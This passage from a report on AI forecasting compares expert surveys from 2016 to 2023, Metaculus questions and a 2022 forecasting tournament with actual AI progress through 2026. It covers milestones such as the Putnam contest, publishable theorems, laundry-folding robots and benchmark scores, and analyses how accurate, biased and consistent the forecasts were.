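Neither group predicted the individual tasks well. On the same gradings, the probabilities group's Brier score is about 0.33 and the years group's is about 0.28. Both are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% for every task, and neither group clearly beats 0.25 under any grading of the doubtful tasks. Laundry and the two mathematics tasks account for more than a third of the years group's error.

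### The Putnam contest

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has 12 problems worth ten points each, so hard that a typical entrant scores close to zero. The survey's task was for AI to do as well as the best entrants. Respondents asked for years gave this a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. Those asked for probabilities gave it a 5% chance by 2026.

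AI reached this milestone in 2025. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, DeepSeekMath-V2, that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student had scored 90. The solutions to that contest were already online, so the model could have seen them in training. But the problems in the next contest, in December 2025, were new to everyone, and a system from the start-up Axiom Math eventually solved all 12, with proofs that a computer could check, though some took longer than the six hours that students get.

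Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, suggest that these were not flukes. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, enough for a gold medal, and a year later a model from RedNote, a Chinese social-media company, got every point (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every leading model reached the gold-medal standard on the latest Olympiad.

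### Publishable theorems

The experts expected research mathematics to be the last of the 32 tasks AI would achieve. Unlike contest problems, research problems aren't guaranteed to have a known solution that a strong student can find in an hour or so. To succeed, AI had to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for the top journals of 2016, "including generating the theorems to prove". The years group gave this a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066, while the probabilities group gave it a 5% chance by 2026.

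For most of the following decade they seemed to be right. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, recalls that language models were toys for serious mathematics in 2024 but useful for "a lot of stuff" by mid-autumn 2025. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof, though the grade in that headline was soon out of date.

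At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day and this time disclosed that it had posed about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases.

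The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the zeros still in question on the center line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had only managed to exclude them from a sliver of the strip that keeps getting narrower. The OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was settled six weeks later.

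These results can be compared with each part of the experts' definition. The easiest part is the standard of the top journals. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, found that the model had used one of his favorite tricks to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called its solutions "deeply creative".

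Whether "routinely" is the right word depends on what one compares the model with. It failed on about nine-tenths of the problems, but mathematicians had solved none of them. It produced over 230 full solutions, more than most mathematicians publish in a lifetime. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost roughly $100 to $1,000. The zeta result was an exception, which OpenAI produced by a different procedure. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

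The model also worked largely alone. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Similarly, The Washington Post reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved an eighty-year-old problem of Paul Erdős without human input. People were more involved in some other successes. For example, they used the same model to write up the August results, and an Anthropic employee worked with Claude models on the Riemann hypothesis.

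A skeptic could still object that AI hasn't done the last part, generating the theorems to prove, because people chose the 4,000 problems. dynomight lists having ideas for theorems among the steps of doing mathematics, and finds AI good at some steps but still bad at others, so that overall it makes a mathematician perhaps 50% more productive. On the other hand, a long proof needs many intermediate results that nobody has stated before, and the model had to invent them. The proof about the zeta function includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. A strict judge could consider the task unfinished until AI regularly picks its own questions and the answers interest other mathematicians. But the survey question was what a leading lab could achieve within a year if it tried, and in late 2026 a lab could probably meet even that standard.

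Counting solved problems can exaggerate progress if the problems are obscure. For example, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's online list of problems posed by Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but a number of these had already been solved years before. To avoid this, djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

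The same analysis tests whether AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be found just by searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. The share was 21% for OpenAI's October release.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who understood their ideas would find some. The theorem task therefore matters mainly for its effect on science. It was one of the best choices on the list, but its forecast date was the least accurate.

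The experts' median forecast for this milestone was 40 years too late, the largest error in the survey. The error looks less severe when judged by probability, since the same experts gave the milestone a 5% or 10% chance of being reached by 2026. The Putnam result was not an independent surprise, because the same advances produced both. Mathematics turned out to suit how developers train language models, because a computer can check the answers.

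### Laundry before essays

Respondents who gave years expected a robot to fold laundry about a year and a half before a computer could write a good history essay. Those who gave probabilities separated the tasks more sharply, giving folding laundry a 55% chance by 2026 and assembling Lego 57.5%, but writing the essay only 25%. Both groups expected bestselling novels, success in the Putnam math competition and publishable theorems to come decades later.

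The actual order was very different. AI could write simple programs by 2021 and passable essays by early 2023. It matched the best Putnam students in 2025. In 2026 it beat the best human pace over 5 km and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. That year it still couldn't fold a pile of shirts as fast as a shop employee. Levermore had already noticed in 2023 that progress in text and code was ahead of the experts' expectations, while robotics and games lagged behind.

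The respondents may have ranked many of the tasks by how hard people find them. Very few people can write a bestseller or win the Putnam, while a new shop employee learns to fold shirts in an afternoon. This doesn't explain every answer. Very few people can win a 5 km race either, yet the experts expected a robot to do that by 2026.

There had also been a famous demonstration of a robot folding laundry, and nothing comparable for essays. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, picked up 50 crumpled towels one after another and folded every one correctly, at about 25 minutes per towel. The towels were all rectangular, whereas a shop also sells shirts, dresses and trousers, which crumple into many more shapes and need different folds. Still, in 2016 it would have been natural to think that the hard part was over and that faster computers would make the robot fast enough.

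## The survey repeated in 2019, 2022 and 2023

Researchers repeated the survey three times over the next seven years. By the last round, in October 2023, the experts had seen what ChatGPT could do, and their answers show how much that changed their minds. The answers also help show how people come up with dates, since someone with a settled view of when something will happen should name roughly the same year each time they are asked, unless something has changed in between.

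### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who worked on the 2016 survey, also worked on the first repeat. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The team wanted milestones that were high-impact, easy for respondents to understand and plausibly resolvable, but admits that it couldn't always have all three.

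Eighteen of the 32 tasks from 2016 were kept, including the mathematics, essay, translation, Python, laundry and Lego tasks and the video game Angry Birds. The 14 omitted tasks included all three about answering questions. Omitting those three made the list's coverage worse, because people now use AI to answer questions all the time.

The survey team added four milestones after consulting other AI researchers. The second column below gives the years group's median date for a 50% chance of reaching each milestone, and the third gives the probabilities group's median answer. Each figure is based on answers from 12 to 25 people.

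| New milestone in 2019 | Even odds | Chance within ten years | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a serious flaw in widely used software, mainly by reading its code | 2025 | 80% | Met |
| Beat the best human team in the final of DEF CON's hacking contest | 2024 | 50% | Unclear |
| Assemble an IKEA chair from the manual faster than the median person | 2025 | 90% | Not met |
| Drive better than the median person in a wide range of conditions | 2029 | 70% | Open |

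The software-flaw milestone was an excellent choice, and its date was good. In late 2024 Google reported that Big Sleep, its language-model agent, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on billions of devices. The hacking contest is harder to judge because it requires a human team that makes little use of AI, and by 2026 such a team was hard to find. In 2018 two robot arms in Singapore assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but people had programmed the steps in advance. Nobody appears to have shown a robot that works from the manual and beats an ordinary customer.

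Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the milestones easier to judge by asking when somebody would have "achieved and made public" the result, rather than when the task would be feasible. The new wording didn't settle every case. They count the Atari milestone, beating professional testers at all the old Atari games, as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57. Alexander, grading the nearly identical task from 2016, still marked it as not achieved in 2023. Other tasks went unjudged because nobody ran the test. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues thought language models might already be able to write the history essay, but they knew of nobody who had checked.

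The forecasts for mathematics improved most. Among respondents asked for dates, the median forecast for a 50% chance of AI matching the best Putnam entrants moved from 2051 to 2032, and the one for AI proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2039. Both new dates were still too late, but by much less.

Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 repeated milestones had moved earlier, even though the new wording was stricter. Part of this shift may come from another change in the questions. The probabilities group now gave probabilities for 1, 5 and 10 years ahead instead of 10, 20 and 50, so ten years went from the shortest option to the longest. The median ten-year probability rose for all 18 tasks. For the history essay it rose from 25% to 85%, although the task had changed from a high-school essay to a harder one, ten pages for a college class. The people who gave dates had no such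 change in their options, and their median date moved earlier for only seven of the 18 milestones.

### Poker in 2027

AI Impacts ran the next round between June and August 2022 and received 738 responses. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that they kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already done it.

The results look terrible beside those of 2016. Alexander found nine tasks that AI had achieved before the new median date, and none that it had achieved on time or late. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of its happening so soon. (The count would be eleven if he had included transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, which he had marked as achieved when grading the 2016 forecasts.)

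Some of these dates were for things AI had already done. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had been able to do so since 2021. They gave poker the same date as the Putnam contest, which was still far beyond any AI system.

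These questions were arguably misleading, because most people don't expect a survey about future achievements to include ones that have already happened. Respondents who saw poker on the list may have assumed that the researchers meant something harder and given a date for that instead, though a few did answer "zero years".

This objection doesn't apply to the tasks that ChatGPT achieved. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed, and Alexander reports that the people judging the milestones credited it with five of them. Going by the dates in his table, the five were answering three kinds of question, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and learning to sort long lists. Nobody had publicly achieved these when the respondents answered, so asking about them was not a trick. The right answer was still "now" by the survey's definition of feasible, since a leading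 lab could evidently do them within a year. The median forecasts were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

The judges' decisions are debatable, because the original ChatGPT could not search the internet, which two of the question-answering tasks require, and may not have learned to sort lists in the way the survey meant. But developers added web search in 2023, and moving these dates by a year would make little difference to forecasts that were off by four years or more.

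The respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. They expected Angry Birds to come first, in 2024, and AI had not yet beaten the best human players when Alexander wrote in June 2023.

Experts have made similar mistakes since, including another five-year forecast that came true within months. The median expert on a later panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

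### A distance that sounds reasonable

Alexander suggests that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded right for a hard but not hopeless problem. An expert on robot arms, for example, may never have thought about when AI will write essays. Suppose such respondents say six years, which means 2022 if they are asked in 2016 and 2028 if they are asked in 2022. If AI then writes the essay in 2023, the 2016 group will look much better at forecasting than the 2022 group, although both used the same rule of thumb. This resembles Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away.

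The six years between the surveys allow a rough test. If respondents had fixed dates in mind, the medians should not have moved. If they always gave the same distance, every date should have slipped by six years. The median slip was three years, halfway between. (The mean was only about one year, because theorems, the Putnam contest and bestselling novels moved 29, 24 and 14 years earlier.)

The 2016 medians clustered at exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years and another six were exactly ten. Eight tasks went from ten years to five, so their date moved only from 2026 to 2027. Five others kept the same round number, so their dates slipped by six years. Respondents seem to have chosen from a few round numbers, and the progress they had seen led them to pick a smaller one for only some tasks.

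Forecasters can reasonably push a date back if robots have made little progress with laundry in six years. But slow progress doesn't explain the forecast for answering questions that have no definite answer. That milestone stayed ten years away in the forecasts while language models were improving rapidly, and ChatGPT met it within months of the 2022 survey.

Many of the narrow forecasts stayed roughly the same number of years away from one survey to the next, but the forecast for HLMI, the surveys' version of human-level AI, did not. Its even-odds date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, going from 2061 to 2060, as one would expect if respondents had a fixed date in mind, but then jumped in the 2023 survey.

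### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the 2016 gap between forecasts for automating every task and forecasts for automating every occupation reappeared in 2022 and 2023. The gap is the strongest evidence that people make up their answers on the spot.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
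| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. If respondents had thought this through, the two dates should be close. Alexander compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Few people were confused about what the words meant, but a question's wording can sway someone with no firm opinion.

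Grace and colleagues are more cautious, because the wording wasn't the only difference. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". These are reasonable explanations for part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that they account for a difference of seventy years or more.

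In 2023, the AI researchers surveyed named jobs they expected to be among the last automated. The largest category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. The researchers may have been thinking of their own work. By 2026, programming and mathematics were among the fields in which AI had advanced furthest.

Changing the substance of a survey question can have surprisingly little effect on the answers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents put the chance at 50% by 2060. The 2016 survey had used a much harder standard, doing every task better and more cheaply, but its 50% date was 2058 when recalculated by the same method. Researchers might have become more pessimistic between the surveys,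 and there is a hint of this among 49 people who answered the original question in both years. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance. It is at least as likely that respondents read both definitions as "human-level AI" and gave a date for that.

### The tasks added in 2023

The October 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 after a pilot study tested whether payment would bring in more replies (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). About 250 people considered each task, compared with a few dozen in 2016.

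The researchers added seven tasks to the original 32. All but one of the new tasks are desk work, and nearly all are written as jobs that an agent must complete from a short description "without more input from humans". Each date is when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance that AI can do the task.

| Task added in 2023 | Even odds | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a website that can take payments | By 2028 | Met |
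| Download an open language model and fine-tune it to improve a benchmark score | By 2028 | Met |
| Find and patch a security flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users | By 2033 | Met |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Probably met |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not met |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for such a conference | 2042 | Probably met |
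| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met in 2026 |

By 2025, coding agents could easily build the payment site and fine-tune the model, so the forecast dates were about three years too late. A convenient date for finding security flaws is August 2025, when the organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, announced that the finalists' autonomous systems had found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software, as well as dozens that the organizers had planted.

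The two research tasks are harder to grade because a good paper has to contain an idea worth testing. A system from Sakana AI wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop in early 2025, but workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the task is very likely feasible by now in the survey's sense.

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off, since AI did in three years what the experts had expected to take 27. The task's examples include the Millennium Prize problems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. Humans helped with that proof, but a strict judge could instead count the Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved alone.

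These respondents had used ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had been out for seven months, but they still expected a robot to wire a house two years before AI could write a good machine-learning paper and ten years before AI could solve a famous mathematical problem. Their forecasts for publishable theorems had not improved since 2022. Among people asked for dates, the answers in the two years were nearly identical, and the combined forecast was 2045.

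### Thirteen years in one year

The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 in little over a year, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The date for an even chance of automating every occupation came forward by 48 years but was still in the next century.

The forecasts for the milestones barely moved, which suggests that completed milestones were not the reason experts revised their date for human-level AI. Of the 32 repeated tasks, 21 had earlier dates and 11 had later ones, and the average change was one year. Grace and colleagues also compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 tasks now had later dates, despite seven years of rapid progress. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues had found no correlation between the dates people gave for the milestones and the dates they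 gave for human-level AI.

ChatGPT seems to have changed respondents' general sense of how close human-level AI was, without leading them to reconsider each task. Of the four named occupations, their views changed most about their own. Excluding extreme answers, respondents who gave dates expected AI research to be automated about 22 years earlier on average than in the previous survey, compared with about three years earlier for retail sales and almost no change for truck driving. This change was in the right direction, since AI later took over much more of the work of writing software than of driving trucks.

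### What repetition preserved

These comparisons are possible because AI Impacts kept the 2016 questions almost word for word. It could therefore show that dates were slipping and that a question about occupations always produced a much later answer than one about tasks. The 2019 survey's new wording was better suited to deciding whether a milestone had been met, but its different definitions, essay and time periods make it hard to tell whether the experts had changed their minds.

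Reusing the same tasks also preserved the list's gaps. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, the researchers were still asking about the tasks that had interested machine-learning researchers in 2016. A quarter of these concerned games, and none required writing a program longer than a sorting routine. The 2019 team had added a task on finding software flaws, and the experts had predicted its timing fairly accurately. The task was missing again in 2022 and returned only in 2023, so the three AI Impacts surveys don't show how expectations about one of AI's most consequential abilities changed between 2016 and 2023.

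The 2023 survey kept all the old tasks and added seven new ones, which was a reasonable compromise. With only 352 respondents, as in 2016, each extra task would have left fewer answers for the rest, but 2,778 respondents were enough to cover them all. The additions still came late. The researchers added fine-tuning a language model after language models had become famous, and by then most of the new tasks were only two or three years away. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that a fourth round had taken place in 2024 and that its results would appear soon.

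## Forecasting platforms and tournaments: from Metaculus to benchmark questions

Metaculus, which opened in 2015, lets anyone forecast and scores every forecaster, whereas AI Impacts surveyed experts every few years without scoring them individually. Other organizations later ran similar tournaments and surveys, some with prize money.

### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus has published two combined forecasts for each question. The Community Prediction is the median of everyone's answers, with more weight on recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises" the result, moving it away from 50%. The usual argument for extremising is that people know different things, so if ten people each arrive at 70% for separate reasons, their combined reasons justify a higher figure.

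Metaculus scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, averaged over the time each question is open. If the forecast is 40% for the first third of that time and 10% for the rest, and the event doesn't happen, the score is ⅓ × 0.16 + ⅔ × 0.01 = 0.06. The last weeks before a question closes, when the answer may be fairly obvious, count as much as the first weeks.

Many AI questions ask for a date or a number, so forecasters draw a curve over a range of possible answers. After rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1, let *F*(*x*) be the probability they give to an answer of *x* or less. If the true answer is *o*, the score is

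∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*o* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where 1{*o* ≤ *x*} equals 1 if *o* is no greater than *x*, and 0 otherwise. This is the average Brier score for all the yes-or-no questions of the form "Will the answer be *x* or less?" Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the range scores about 0.08 if the answer is exactly in the middle and 0.33 if it is at either end.

### What the early questions asked

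One of the oldest AI questions on Metaculus, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, is about a text-only version of the test and has a Community Prediction of 60% from 791 people. A series from 2018 covered disasters, including whether an AI failure would be the cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurred. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran another set of questions on a separate part of its site, where leading forecasters and AI safety researchers made the predictions.

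Metaculus's AI questions came to cover capabilities, funding for laboratories, legislation, company strategy, the popularity of research fields, public adoption, export bans and hardware. The surveys of the same period had no milestones for most of these subjects. But a wide range of questions leaves fewer forecasters for each one. *An examination of Metaculus’ resolved AI predictions* found that the median question on the separate AI site had 12 predictions a quarter of the way through its life, compared with 39 for AI questions on the main site.

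### The record on AI questions

A crowd of forecasters should at least be able to beat a rule that knows nothing about AI. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tried a rule that looks only at how earlier questions in the same category turned out. If *r* questions have resolved and *y* of them resolved "yes", the rule gives the next one a probability of

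(1 + *y*) / (2 + *r*).

After ten questions with three yeses, for instance, it gives 4/12, or 33%. Grilo applied it to 56 resolved AI questions and compared the result with Metaculus's scores, which cover 64.

| Brier score | AI questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base-rate rule | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |

The community beat the rule on AI, but by less than a third of its margin across all subjects. The weighted Metaculus Prediction kept about 70% of its usual margin, so how forecasters were weighted evidently mattered a great deal on AI. The community's score of 0.210 matches that of the experts in the 2016 survey, but the community had an advantage because the experts had to answer years in advance and could not update their answers.

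Forecasts made early in a question's life are a fairer test. When Grilo scored forecasts a tenth of the way through, the community's score on AI worsened to 0.226 and the Metaculus Prediction's to 0.182. On the 13 AI questions that could be scored a full year before resolution, the community scored 0.254, no better than answering 50% every time, while the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107. On seven questions from a series called "AI Milestones", the community (0.219) did worse than the base-rate rule (0.200). These samples are too small to settle much, but they give no reason to think that a crowd is good at dating AI milestones far in advance.

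Metaculus objected when an earlier analysis described its AI forecasts as near chance. It calculated a community score of 0.207 for all 64 yes-or-no questions and argued that some questions are hard. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is worse than 0.207 whenever *p* is between about 30% and 70%. In Metaculus's simulations, forecasts as uncertain as the community's would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time even if perfectly calibrated. This is a good defense of the forecasters' honesty about their uncertainty, but forecasts this uncertain were less useful to anyone who needed to know what would happen.

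Metaculus did better on the 88 AI questions with numbers or dates as answers. The community scored 0.096 (lower is better), against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the question's range. That baseline is easy to beat, however. The question's writer chooses the range, and if a sensible person can rule out half of it, they will score better than the baseline without knowing much about AI.

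These averages hide errors in opposite directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on particular AI topics, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices. These errors canceled out, so the tournament as a whole appeared unbiased.

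Prieto doubts that the questions can support the conclusion that AI was getting better at tests faster than it was changing the world. Many of them measured something other than AI progress. The computing questions included the combined power of the 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon afterwards.

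### The two questions on general AI

Metaculus's two best-known AI questions date from 2020. They ask when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each question has a list of four abilities, and a single unified system must have all of them. This condition excludes the bundle of narrow programs that worried the authors of the Knoxville roadmap. (One of the tests in the second list came out in 2021, so Metaculus must have revised the wording after opening the question.)

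| Question | Required ability | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Arguably met in 2025 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust test of ambiguous sentences | Very probably met since about 2024 |
| Weakly general | Score as well as the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Score met in 2023; limit on training data not met |
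| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Not shown |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose the machine | Not shown |
| General | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average met in 2024; minimum in doubt |
| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt | Probably met since 2025 |
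| General | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions | Not met |

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met every condition of the weaker milestone except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the ambiguous sentences, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

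A strict judge could dispute all three. In a typical ambiguous sentence, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. GPT-3 scored close to 90% on the original collection of such sentences but only about 78% on WinoGrande, a larger collection built to be harder to solve by shortcuts. The question gives WinoGrande as its example of a robust test, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023. Later models are almost certainly past 90%, but by then developers had little interest in reporting the result.

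GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, above the roughly 600 that the Metaculus question requires. But the question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That was a sensible precaution in 2020 against a system that memorized old papers. Language models are now trained on much of the public internet, which surely includes more than ten exams, and no company is going to remove them to meet this condition.

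The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, has not taken place since 2019. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous". GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations is probably the closest anyone will come to winning the silver medal, but deciding whether it counts requires judgment.

*Montezuma's Revenge* was a natural choice in 2020 because the player has to fetch keys, climb ladders and jump over skulls for a long time before scoring. Programs that learn by trial and error therefore get almost no reward at first, as OpenAI's agents did on booking forms. Researchers at Uber built a program that finished the game, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play.

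Language models have since learned other games. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives its score as 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Players can take as long as they like between moves in these games, while the 1984 Atari game needs well-timed jumps. A leading laboratory could quite possibly still complete the task if it tried, but it has little commercial reason to.

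The same lack of incentive affects the stronger question. Companies generally train their assistants to admit to being AI, so nobody is preparing a product for a two-hour Turing test. The exam requirement uses the 57 subjects of a benchmark called MMLU. Researchers who checked a sample of its virology questions found errors in more than half, so a model that knew virology perfectly could score below 75% against the official answers. Assembling the model car is the only requirement that still looks hard, because, like the survey's Lego set, it needs a robot that can handle hundreds of small parts.

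In early 2020 the Metaculus community expected the weakly general system around 2050. A later forecast, reported in an undated item on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, was January 2026, but that month passed without a resolution. In the first half of 2026 the community's forecast was June 2028 for the weakly general system and February 2033 for the general one. Later that year the dates were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, with a 50% chance that the weakly general system would arrive between September 2026 and November 2029.

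Even the latest of these dates for weakly general AI is about 20 months later than the old forecast of January 2026, although AI had improved enormously in between. The date moved back because forecasters were increasingly predicting whether somebody would run an odd test and how strictly Metaculus would read its own conditions, not because they had lost faith in AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction sites frustrate their users by "gaming resolution criteria". Here the problem arose without any gaming, because conditions that were precise and reasonable when written became poor measures of AI progress.

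Without stated conditions, nobody can check a claim that a milestone has been reached. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. As the AGI Society points out, neither of them specified a definition or test.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem on its near-term AI questions by asking mostly about existing benchmarks. It ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and the others were superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The organizers wanted to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters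 get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved.

The AI results surprised nearly everyone. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
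| QuALITY | Questions about passages several thousand words long | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Six problems that need full written proofs | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. These scores exaggerate how bad the forecasters were, because the four outcomes were not independent. The same advances in language models lay behind all of them, and someone who expected those advances would have expected AI to score highly on all four. The forecasters therefore made one large mistake that was counted four times. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

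The Olympiad result was the most surprising. In 2022 the typical superforecaster expected an AI to win gold around 2035, and the typical expert around 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, using general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Two people who had argued about AI for years also missed it, though by less. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on their disagreement, records a probability below 8% for the AI researcher Paul Christiano and one above 16% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's figure was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whether or not anyone entered an AI in the contest.

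The participants were too optimistic about some new technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

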